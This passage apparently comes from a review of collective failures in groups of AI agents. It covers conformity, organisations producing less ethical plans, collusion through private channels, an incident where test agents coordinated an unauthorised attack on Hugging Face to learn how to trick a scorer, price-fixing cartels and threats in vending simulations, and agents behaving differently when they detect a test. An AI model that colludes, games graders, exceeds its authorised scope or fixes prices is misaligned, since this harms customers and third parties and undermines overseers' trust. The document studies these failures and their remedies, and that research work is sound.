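De Marzo and colleagues found groups that behave as the formula predicts. Agents running on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, always moved towards "gender self-identification" when they started evenly split between that and "biological sex classification". When 90% of them started with "biological sex classification", almost every run ended with that opinion. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, agents running on the same model always returned to renewable energy. More than 60% of the opinion pairs fell within the limit for Gemma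 3 27B, about 60% for a Gemini model and about 30% for GPT-5 mini.

Outsiders can also push a group from one opinion to the other. In one example, the researchers added 35 agents that always supported "biological sex classification" to 50 ordinary agents. After the researchers removed the added agents, the ordinary ones kept their new opinion. The fixed agents made up 41% of the combined group, but De Marzo and colleagues report that fewer than 10% are enough in some cases. On renewable energy, even 225 fixed agents had no lasting effect on 50 ordinary ones.

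In this experiment, "aligned" means only that agents follow their model's default preference. The pairs of options include tea and coffee, and pizza and pasta. No principal had asked the agents to support anything, so a group that settles on pasta has not failed anyone. On contested political questions, a developer may not want its model to take sides. The result would be more worrying if a principal clearly wanted one of the answers, such as when the agents are deciding whether to delete a customer's records.

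The set-up also made conformity easy because the agents saw positions without reasons, could reply only with an opinion, and did little or no reasoning before they answered. Rewording the prompt did not change the shape of the curve, but it could move a particular pair of opinions across the limit.

The formula describes how one agent responds to a list, so a tester could measure β and h with a single agent and invented peers. De Marzo and colleagues point out that an attacker could manipulate a single model in the same way. The weakness is therefore already present in each agent, but testers will miss it if they leave out peers. Using more capable models may not fix this, because larger models tended to follow the majority more closely than smaller ones.

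### Many agents making the same choice

Copies of a model can also act alike without seeing what the others have chosen. When Anthropic had 30 agents start building a computer game at the same time, 18 of them gave their version of the code the same name. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

These coincidences are harmless, but the same tendency can overwhelm a shared resource. In another experiment, Anthropic asked agents to get jobs through a computer system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents soon flooded the system with requests, using programs that repeated them 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

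To see why an agent might do this, suppose ten agents share a queue that gives each agent places in proportion to the requests it sends. If each sends one request a second, each gets 10% of the places. If one agent sends two, its share rises to 2/11, or about 18%. If they all send two, each is back to 10%, and the queue has twice as many requests to handle. The incentives are the same as for the two fishing boats. An agent that held back alone would lose places to the others, so it is hard to call any one of them disloyal to its principal.

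Similarity could in principle help, because an agent that knew the others would copy its choice would have a reason to show restraint. But in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure as the fishing example, Anthropic's agents all settled on the same strategy and took the selfish option at the same time, even though they could talk to one another.

Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and often run on different models. The danger is greatest where many similar agents face the same situation at once, as with the trading firms that share a model.

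Better models avoided some collisions. In a longer version of the game-building project, Anthropic ran groups of 10 to 80 agents for 12 hours, and every group produced a bad game. As the groups grew, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents merged a much smaller share of their changes into the finished code, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of theirs, but mainly by working on separate files. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked on the same files and still merged most of their changes.

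### Facts that never reach the group

Agents with a common goal can also make a poor decision because they fail to combine what each of them knows. Suppose four agents are choosing between two job candidates. All four know the same three good things about candidate A, and each knows a different good thing about candidate B. Each agent on its own would prefer A, but together they know four points for B and only three for A. If they discuss only what they all know, they will hire A, the weaker candidate.

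Anthropic had groups of four agents discuss and then vote on decisions of this kind, including hiring, investment and buying property, with 400 trials for each model. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option in about 85% of trials, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of other models. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

Most groups did worse than the 50% expected from guessing between two options, because the facts they shared favored the wrong one. The same facts would have misled each member alone, so the experiment shows that the groups failed to use what their members knew, not that a group is worse than its members. Each agent may have sincerely tried to help and still served its principal badly.

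Telling agents to trust their colleagues more might make them easier to mislead. In a separate test, an agent had to make decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. Anthropic did not warn the agent that a source might be unreliable, but the agent could have noticed that the reports contradicted each other. When the scout lied most, Mythos 5 made about 85% of decisions correctly and the Sonnet models about 62%. Anthropic warns that simply making agents more trusting or more sceptical would fix one failure and worsen the other. But Mythos 5 did best on both tests, so a model can improve at both. This fits Hammond and colleagues' expectation that miscoordination will decline as agents become more capable.

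### Organisations that leave ethics out

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes the closest comparison between a group and a single agent. The researchers gave the same 12 tasks to individual agents and to organisations of agents with different roles and a common goal. Ten of the tasks, modelled on cases in which US federal agencies had taken action against companies, asked a consultancy for a business plan. In one, a regional bank wants to grow and raise its profits, a goal that had led a real lender to discriminate against borrowers.

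The other two tasks involved writing software. One program had to recommend 50 news articles with as many views as possible, and false stories drew more views. The other had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one, so a program could save money by missing cases.

With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. For the consultancy tasks, an AI grader scored ethics from 1 to 7 using principles from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and single agents scored 2.92 points higher. Some of this gap arose because single agents refused more requests and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score, but the gap was still 2.27 points without the refusals. Human raters who did not know which plans came from organisations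 also found those plans less ethical, averaging 0.38 against 0.72 for single agents on a scale from 0 to 1.

The transcripts suggest how this happened. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections or web searches, contributed to a plan without considering its ethics, whereas a single agent had to think about the whole plan. Agents who raised concerns by email got no response, and their colleagues then stopped writing to them. In one software run, an agent asked a colleague to approve a method that maximised misinformation. The colleague had written a more balanced method itself but approved this one without comment.

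The single agents ran on the same model and faced the same request as the organisation, a control that comparisons of this kind often lack. They also received the list of roles and instructions to simulate a discussion among them, so playing a part in a company can't easily explain the difference. For Opus 4.1, the study is good evidence that aligned agents don't necessarily form an aligned organisation. But it measures alignment against Anthropic's principles rather than the client's wishes, and a client who cared only about profit would have preferred the organisation's plan.

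Shen and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the newer Opus 4.5. The table shows how much lower organisations scored than single agents on ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| News recommendations | 0.14 | 0.14 |

A better model nearly closed the gap on the consultancy and sepsis tasks, as we would expect if the agents are at fault. On the news task, Opus 4.5 improved by the same amount alone and in an organisation, so the organisation still behaved worse. The organisations' lead in business scores on the consultancy task also shrank, from 0.55 to 0.06. Much of their earlier success may have come from proposing things that a single agent would not.

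The gap also depends on who developed the model. Sonnet 4 showed a large gap, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini showed no general gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics in both settings, which left less room for an organisation to do worse, and GPT-5 mini struggled to send emails in the right format. Shen and colleagues therefore claim only that, in some realistic cases, a single agent's good behaviour does not persist in an organisation.

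### A private channel between two colleagues

The agents in those organisations had a business goal that conflicted with ethics. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) removed that conflict by giving agents a single shared objective, such as allocating software jobs, arranging patient transfers between hospital departments or scheduling meetings. The group's score was the sum of its members' scores. They then gave two of the agents a private channel, without telling them to use it for anything improper, and compared the results with those of groups that had only a public channel.

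To detect favouritism, the researchers calculated how much each agent could have added to its own score by choosing differently. If the two agents with the private channel could each have gained 1 and the others could each have gained 3, the pair has an advantage of 2. The channel increased the pair's advantage in 11 of 19 models. An AI judge also rated the conversations for collusion from 0 to 5, and its ratings rose by at least a point for only two models.

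Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models tend to collude when they get a private channel. The advantage rose in 11 of 19 models, which is weak support for this. If the channel made no difference and each model was equally likely to move either way, 11 or more would show an increase about 32% of the time. When the researchers told agents to maximise the pair's joint score, the advantage rose in 15 models. An increase in 15 or more would happen by chance only about 1% of the time.

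Some of the messages that agents sent without being told to collude look like ordinary teamwork. In one, an agent tells its partner which job it will take and suggests they avoid duplicating work. Two agents with an extra channel can plan better than two without one, even if neither wants to disadvantage anyone. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of more communication. When agents weren't told to collude, the private channel had little effect on the group's overall result.

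Talk of collusion did not reliably predict behaviour. Some agents planned to collude but then did not act collusively, while others gained an advantage without saying anything the judge found suspicious. Someone who looked at only the messages or only the actions would misjudge some of the groups.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a much larger group of agents used an unauthorised channel to do real damage. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could break into software, with fewer safeguards than in its public products, and meant them to work in isolation. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of the agents found an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later took part in the attack on Hugging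 Face, which hosts AI models and data.

Many of the agents had tasks they couldn't complete. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test. These accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents soon found a way to produce the answers by cheating, but feared that the automatic scorer would check how they had got them. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a summary of the METR report, says that the most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so as to trick it. OpenAI's scorer didn't check how answers were produced, so the agents gained nothing from the attack.

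There is clear evidence that agents influenced one another. One recognised that the attack was outside the intended scope of its task but decided to continue because, as Großmann quotes it, "task impossible, peers doing it". Another paused because it thought it should not do unauthorised harm, and a fellow agent then told it to go ahead, setting a six-minute deadline. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for what they called the collective. Of 30 randomly chosen agents that METR examined, nine had received work that traced back to a single organising agent. METR concludes that the agents reached milestones they could not have reached alone.

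It remains disputed whether the group made its members worse or mainly brought together agents that were already misbehaving. Anderson thinks the group aggravated the agents' failures, but notes that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. Such agents may have welcomed an excuse. The data can't settle this because METR analysed only agents that used the board at some point. These 1,200 agents were a small and unusual part of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched in the test.

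Some of the misconduct clearly began with individual agents. One agent set up the main board after concluding that it couldn't solve its task legitimately, and it had no other agents there to imitate. OpenAI found that cheating became more common while it was training a model that drove most of the attack, and that the training had rewarded cheating. Unauthorised messages between agents also increased during training. OpenAI believes these began as an unintended extension of legitimate training in teamwork.

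The attack was a collective failure in the sense that its scale depended on agents working together. But it is poor evidence about how individually aligned agents behave in groups, because an agent that joins an attack it knows its principal has not authorised is not doing what its principal intends.

It is unclear whether the group corrupted agents that had started out aligned. The agent that paused is the most suggestive case, but it had already been preparing to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, so its hesitation doesn't establish that it would have behaved well alone. At least one agent resisted the peer pressure, judging the activity malicious and staying out.

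The investigation also had limits. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts, and AI agents that METR describes as often unreliable did much of the analysis. OpenAI set the scope and could remove non-public information, although METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where its report notes otherwise. To test whether peers can corrupt aligned agents, researchers would need to put agents that reliably stop when they work alone into a group that has already begun to cheat.

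## Whether to change the agents or the rules they interact under

Developers should be able to train away collective failures if faulty agents cause them, but if the cause is incentives, someone has to change what agents gain by causing harm. Researchers have tried both remedies on agents that fix prices or divide markets.

### Training cartels out of Claude

In Vending-Bench 2, a test by Andon Labs, an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent manages stock and prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of them hostile. In the Arena version, several agents run competing machines at the same location and can email one another. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel in this version.

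Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 supports Anderson's report that training in business skills and in resisting hostile agents made Claude behave worse. It describes the effect on the previous model, Opus 4.7, as inadvertent. Anthropic left this training out for Opus 4.8, and Andon Labs then found no clear instances of the earlier misconduct. But the system card describes Vending-Bench 2, where the agent has no rivals to form a cartel with.

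Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model still fixed prices, though less often than earlier models. In one case it considered whether another agent might report it for collusion, decided that the simulation allowed collusion, and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It also frequently threatened rivals with a price war if they broke an agreement. Anderson is right that the lying and unpaid refunds disappeared, but wrong that the cartels and threats did.

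Opus 4.8 was also worse at business than Opus 4.7. It sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers and accepted supplier prices about twice as high. Anthropic links both weaknesses to the removed training. Some of the poor performance probably had another cause, since the model did much better when Andon Labs set it to reason less. The two models may differ in other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the training.

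The improvement did not last. Twelve days later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 had formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally inclined to form cartels, Fable 5 would lead by this much by chance about 5% of the time. In five Arena games, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never did, so whether a cartel formed depended on which models were in the game.

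Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed cartels too. In one game, according to a TechCrunch description quoted in Reece (2026), all the agents bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15, then immediately cut its own price to $2.14. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 recognised that fixing prices could break US law but later proposed similar arrangements.

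Such agents don't need anyone to explain the rule to them. When Opus 4.8 did refuse to collude, Andon Labs thought it seemed to fear the consequences, whereas the older Sonnet 4.5 had objected on ethical grounds. Opus 4.8 often detected that it was in a simulation, so it might behave differently in a real market, but an agent that fears consequences should respond to penalties.

### Warnings, damages and a third seller

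*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) tested three remedies in the market that Fish and colleagues had used for GPT-4. Both sellers ran on DeepSeek-V3.1. The table shows results from seven runs of each remedy, with agents whose prompt told them not to undermine profitability. The last column shows how far the average price had moved from the competitive price towards the monopoly price.

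| Remedy | Average price | Competitive price | Runs above the competitive price | Distance towards the monopoly price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 1.47 | 7 of 7 | 57% |
| Warning in the prompt | 1.58 | 1.47 | 6 of 7 | 24% |
| Damages deducted from profit | 1.51 | 1.47 | 3 of 7 | 8% |
| A third seller | 1.33 | 1.39 | 0 of 7 | −37% |

The warning told agents that a regulator was monitoring the market and that persistently high prices might lead to penalties. It lowered prices, but in most runs they stayed above the competitive level.

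Under the second remedy, a simulated regulator deducted a penalty from each seller every round, equal to the probability of detecting the overcharge times the damages that seller had built up. If both sellers held the monopoly price, the probability of detection would be 66%. Damages lose 10% of their value each round and grow by 15% of the new overcharge, so they would settle at 0.15/0.10 = 1.5 times one round's overcharge. The penalty would then be 0.66 × 1.5, or 99% of the extra revenue from overcharging. It would be about 47% at the average price charged without a remedy, and only 3% at small overcharges.

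The agents lowered their prices even though they saw only their reduced profits, and Garra found no clear evidence in their notes that they had noticed a regulator. A real regulator would struggle to copy this remedy because the formula uses the competitive price, which depends on costs and demand that outsiders seldom know.

The third seller was a simple program that picked a random price near the old competitive level each round and could neither retaliate nor cooperate. Prices fell furthest with this remedy, but an extra seller lowers prices even when nobody colludes, and Garra notes that the experiment combines this effect with that of disrupting collusion. A regulator would also need to find a firm willing to enter the market.

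The evidence is preliminary, since it comes from one model and few runs. The significance tests compare the two versions of the prompt under each remedy, so they don't directly test whether a remedy works better than no remedy.

Changing the agents' instructions also lowered prices. With Fish and colleagues' other prompt, which mentioned that lower prices increase sales volume, the average price was 1.40 without a regulator, lower than under the warning or the damages in the table. However, sellers who earn more with the first prompt have no reason to switch unless a rule requires it or makes the first prompt less profitable.

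### Published rules with fines

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested a fuller set of rules in *Institutional AI*. Two agents each ran a firm that made the same two products, and chose every round how much of each product to make. As in the experiment by Lin and colleagues, each firm could make one of the products more cheaply than the other firm could, so the two could collude by dividing the market.

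The costs and demand from that earlier experiment show why they would. A unit costs a firm 40 or 50 to make, depending on the product, and the price of each product is 100 minus half the total quantity. Under competition, each firm makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other. Both products sell for about 63, and each firm earns about 1,444 a round. If the firms divide the market, each makes 60 units of only its cheaper product, sells them for 70 and earns 1,800.

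An agent therefore gains 356 a round from collusion, and a rule deters it only if the expected penalty is at least that much. If a monitor catches half the violations, a fine of 35% of profit, or 630, costs the agent 315 a round on average, which is too little. A fine of 75% costs it 675 on average, which is enough.

The rules in the experiment worked through the following steps:

1. Before trading started, the system published the rules, the penalties and the ways to return to good standing.
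2. Each round, a simple program looked for suspicious patterns, such as firms changing output in the same direction or one firm dominating a product.
3. A first violation led to a warning. Later ones led to fines of 35%, 75% and then 100% of the round's profit, and finally to a temporary ban from the market.
4. A firm that behaved well for two rounds could earn a credit and use it to reduce a later fine.
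5. Both agents received notices describing their status and how to recover, and a permanent log recorded every decision.

The researchers compared these rules with a market without rules and with one where the prompt forbade collusion. They ran each version 90 times, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and all three pairs of these models. They rated half the runs as severe collusion without rules, 44% with the written prohibition and 6% with the enforced rules.

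The prohibition had inconsistent effects. On a scale from 0 to 4, average collusion fell from 3.20 to 2.40 for Grok-4 Fast but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for GPT-5 Mini. The enforced rules reduced collusion for every model and pair. But publishing them was rarely enough, since the system issued a warning or penalty in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines in total.

The main weakness is that the collusion score measures how the firms divided production rather than what customers paid. In Lin and colleagues' version, firms often made about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. Customers could then buy 85 units of each product at 57.50, which is below the competitive price of about 63. This would still score as severe collusion. Total profits fell by 16% under the enforced rules, but that figure includes the fines, so it doesn't show how much customers gained.

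The monitor also looked for some of the same patterns that the researchers used to score the result. *Institutional AI* acknowledges that agents could learn to stay just inside the limits while keeping prices high. Even so, penalties in the experiment changed the agents' behaviour more reliably than instructions did.

### Pausing a market to break a loop

When programs react to one another within seconds, a fine may arrive too late, but a trading pause stops the reactions. Suppose each fall in a share price triggers automatic sales that cause another fall 1.2 times as large, so the falls keep growing. If a pause gives buyers time to notice the low price and absorb a third of the sales, each fall is only 0.8 times as large as the last, and the crash fades. An initial fall of 0.3% would then lead to further falls totalling about 1.2%.

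The five-second pause in May 2010 may have worked this way, since E-mini prices steadied soon after. US exchanges now pause trading in a single share for five minutes if it stays at the edge of its permitted price range for 15 seconds. They also halt the whole stock market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7% in a day, and again at 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

A pause helps only if something changes while it lasts. If Amazon had stopped the two booksellers from changing prices for a week, their programs would then have gone back to multiplying the prices by 1.268 a day. A price cap would have worked better. Traders can also react to the rule itself. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused trading after a 5% fall and ended it for the day after a 7% fall. The rule gave investors a reason to sell before trading stopped, and the authorities dropped it within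 a week.

### Why competition law needs an agreement

Agents that email one another to fix a price have formed a traditional cartel. The Sherman Act forbids cartels in the United States, and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids them in the EU. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, firms can't avoid liability on the grounds that an algorithm set their prices. It is less clear how US courts would treat an owner whose agent formed a cartel without being asked.

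Tacit collusion is harder to prosecute because the sellers have not agreed to anything, and the relevant part of the Sherman Act covers contracts, combinations and conspiracies. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled that a complaint must do more than describe firms behaving alike. EU law also forbids "concerted practices", which can fall short of an agreement, but it lets each firm adapt independently to its rivals' behaviour.

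The gap exists partly because it is hard to say what a court should order. A seller that matches a rival's price cut is competing, and one that matches a rise may just be facing the same higher costs. An order to ignore rivals' prices could even backfire, because in Wu and Zeevi's model, markets became competitive when every seller tracked its rivals. A court could order lower prices instead, but like Garra's regulator, it would need to know the competitive price.

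Authorities can still act before tacit collusion starts. Both the US and the EU can block a merger that would make coordination more likely by leaving too few sellers in a market.

### Shared software and independent agents

Recent cases mostly concern competitors that use the same pricing service. In August 2024, the US Justice Department and several states sued RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents to landlords. They alleged that landlords gave RealPage private data about their rents and that it used the data to help them align prices. This case fits existing law more easily than tacit collusion does, because the landlords had contracts with RealPage and gave it information.

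In November 2025, the department proposed a settlement with RealPage. RealPage could train its models on private data from competing landlords only if the data were at least a year old, and its software could not use any of this private data when recommending a rent. A monitor would check that RealPage complied. The settlement included no fine and no admission of wrongdoing.

Using the same pricing software as a competitor is not illegal in itself. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court rejected a case against Las Vegas hotels that did so, holding that buying the same service did not by itself restrain competition. The guests who sued no longer claimed that the software pooled the hotels' confidential data.

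California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, targets any "common pricing algorithm", a method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. The law forbids using or distributing one as part of an agreement to restrain trade. It also forbids pressuring others to adopt the algorithm's recommended prices. People who sue under California's competition law no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action, so more cases should reach the stage where firms must hand over evidence.

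In the EU, the *Eturas* case (2016), like the RealPage case, concerned competitors linked by a shared system. A booking system had sent travel agencies a message about a limit on discounts. The Court of Justice held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part in a concerted practice unless they distanced themselves from it.

None of this clearly covers two shops whose separate agents learn to keep prices high by watching each other. If both agents ran on the same language model, someone might argue that the model was a common pricing algorithm under AB 325, but the shops still wouldn't have agreed to anything or pressured anyone. The experiments by Calvano and colleagues and by Fish and colleagues, in which agents could see only prices, are therefore closest to the behaviour that is hardest to address under current law.

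### When the same training helps and harms

Developers can't close this gap just by training agents to cooperate. The two fishing boats face the same payoff table as the two sellers, so an agent that has learned to choose the cooperative option in that table will protect the lake but also overcharge customers. To tell the cases apart, it has to consider people whose gains and losses aren't in the table.

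Keeping promises has the same drawback. The copies of Claude that fought over one piece of software could agree on a truce only if each expected the others to honour it, and a cartel also needs its members to keep their word. According to TechRepublic, Opus 5 broke 11 truces in Andon Labs' tests, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi K3. An agent that breaks its promises this often is a poor partner for any agreement, but its customers may benefit from its unreliability, because training it to be more trustworthy could make its cartels last longer.

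Training agents to resist exploitation could make them more likely to exploit others. Opus 4.7 was harder to cheat than Opus 4.8 but more likely to cheat others. Anthropic says it is working on training that improves business skills while keeping the model ethical. The two aims seem compatible, because an agent can check a supplier's claims without lying to the supplier.

Rules can ease the conflict between cooperation and collusion. Courts enforce ordinary contracts but not cartel agreements. Agents with access to courts could therefore make binding deals over a shared lake, while a cartel would have to rely on trust or retaliation. This would not stop tacit collusion, which works without enforceable promises.

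### Testing groups before release

Developers run some tests of groups of agents before releasing a model. Anthropic had teams of Opus 4.8 agents search the web and write software, but the system card lists these tests under capabilities. The alignment chapter relies mainly on tests of one model at a time, along with Andon Labs' review of Vending-Bench 2. Outside researchers have supplied most of the tests for collective harm described so far, including Vending-Bench Arena, GovSim and COLOSSEUM.

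Tests of a single agent can still catch some group problems if they include simulated peers. When Meridian Labs and the UK AI Security Institute lightly reviewed Opus 4.8's results in one set of simulated scenarios, they found one clear case of seriously concerning behaviour, in which the model had followed another AI system's instructions to take part.

Small tests provide little evidence of how often harm occurs. GPT-5.5 accepted no cartel proposals in five Arena games, but a model that joined cartels in 45% of games would still have about a 5% chance of joining none in five.

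Developers also can't test every group their model might join. Ten models can form 715 groups of four if a model can appear more than once, and varying the prompts or the task would add more cases to test. Some of the other agents may not exist until after the model is released. Testers could start with groups of identical copies and then add the most widely used rival models, but they would have to repeat the tests as new models appeared.

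Agents may also behave differently if they know they are in a test. When asked, Opus 4.8 could distinguish the UK AI Security Institute's recreations of tasks from real ones 79% of the time. If agents form a cartel in a game, the real danger may therefore be smaller than the result suggests, because they may believe that no customers exist. Good behaviour in a test is also weaker evidence if the model suspects that someone is grading it.

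Finally, a test can measure the wrong outcome. Many group tests record whether the agents finish their task or earn money, and a successful cartel would score well on earnings. To detect the harm, testers would also have to record what customers pay.
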